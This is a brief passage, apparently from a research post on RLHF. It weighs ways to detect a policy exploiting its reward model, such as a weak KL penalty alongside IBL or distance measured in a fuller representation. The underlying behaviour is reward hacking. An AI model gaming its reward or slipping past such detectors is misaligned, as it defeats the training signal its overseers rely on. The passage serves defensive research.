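One remedy would be to keep a weak KL penalty alongside IBL, since the KL penalty depends on the probability of the text and not on the reward model's features. Another would be to compute the reward from the compressed representation but measure distance in a fuller one. The penalty would then detect more changes, but if outliers in the fuller representation are as unreliable a sign of exploitation as Miao and colleagues found them to be in the standard reward model, it would also discourage many harmless changes.
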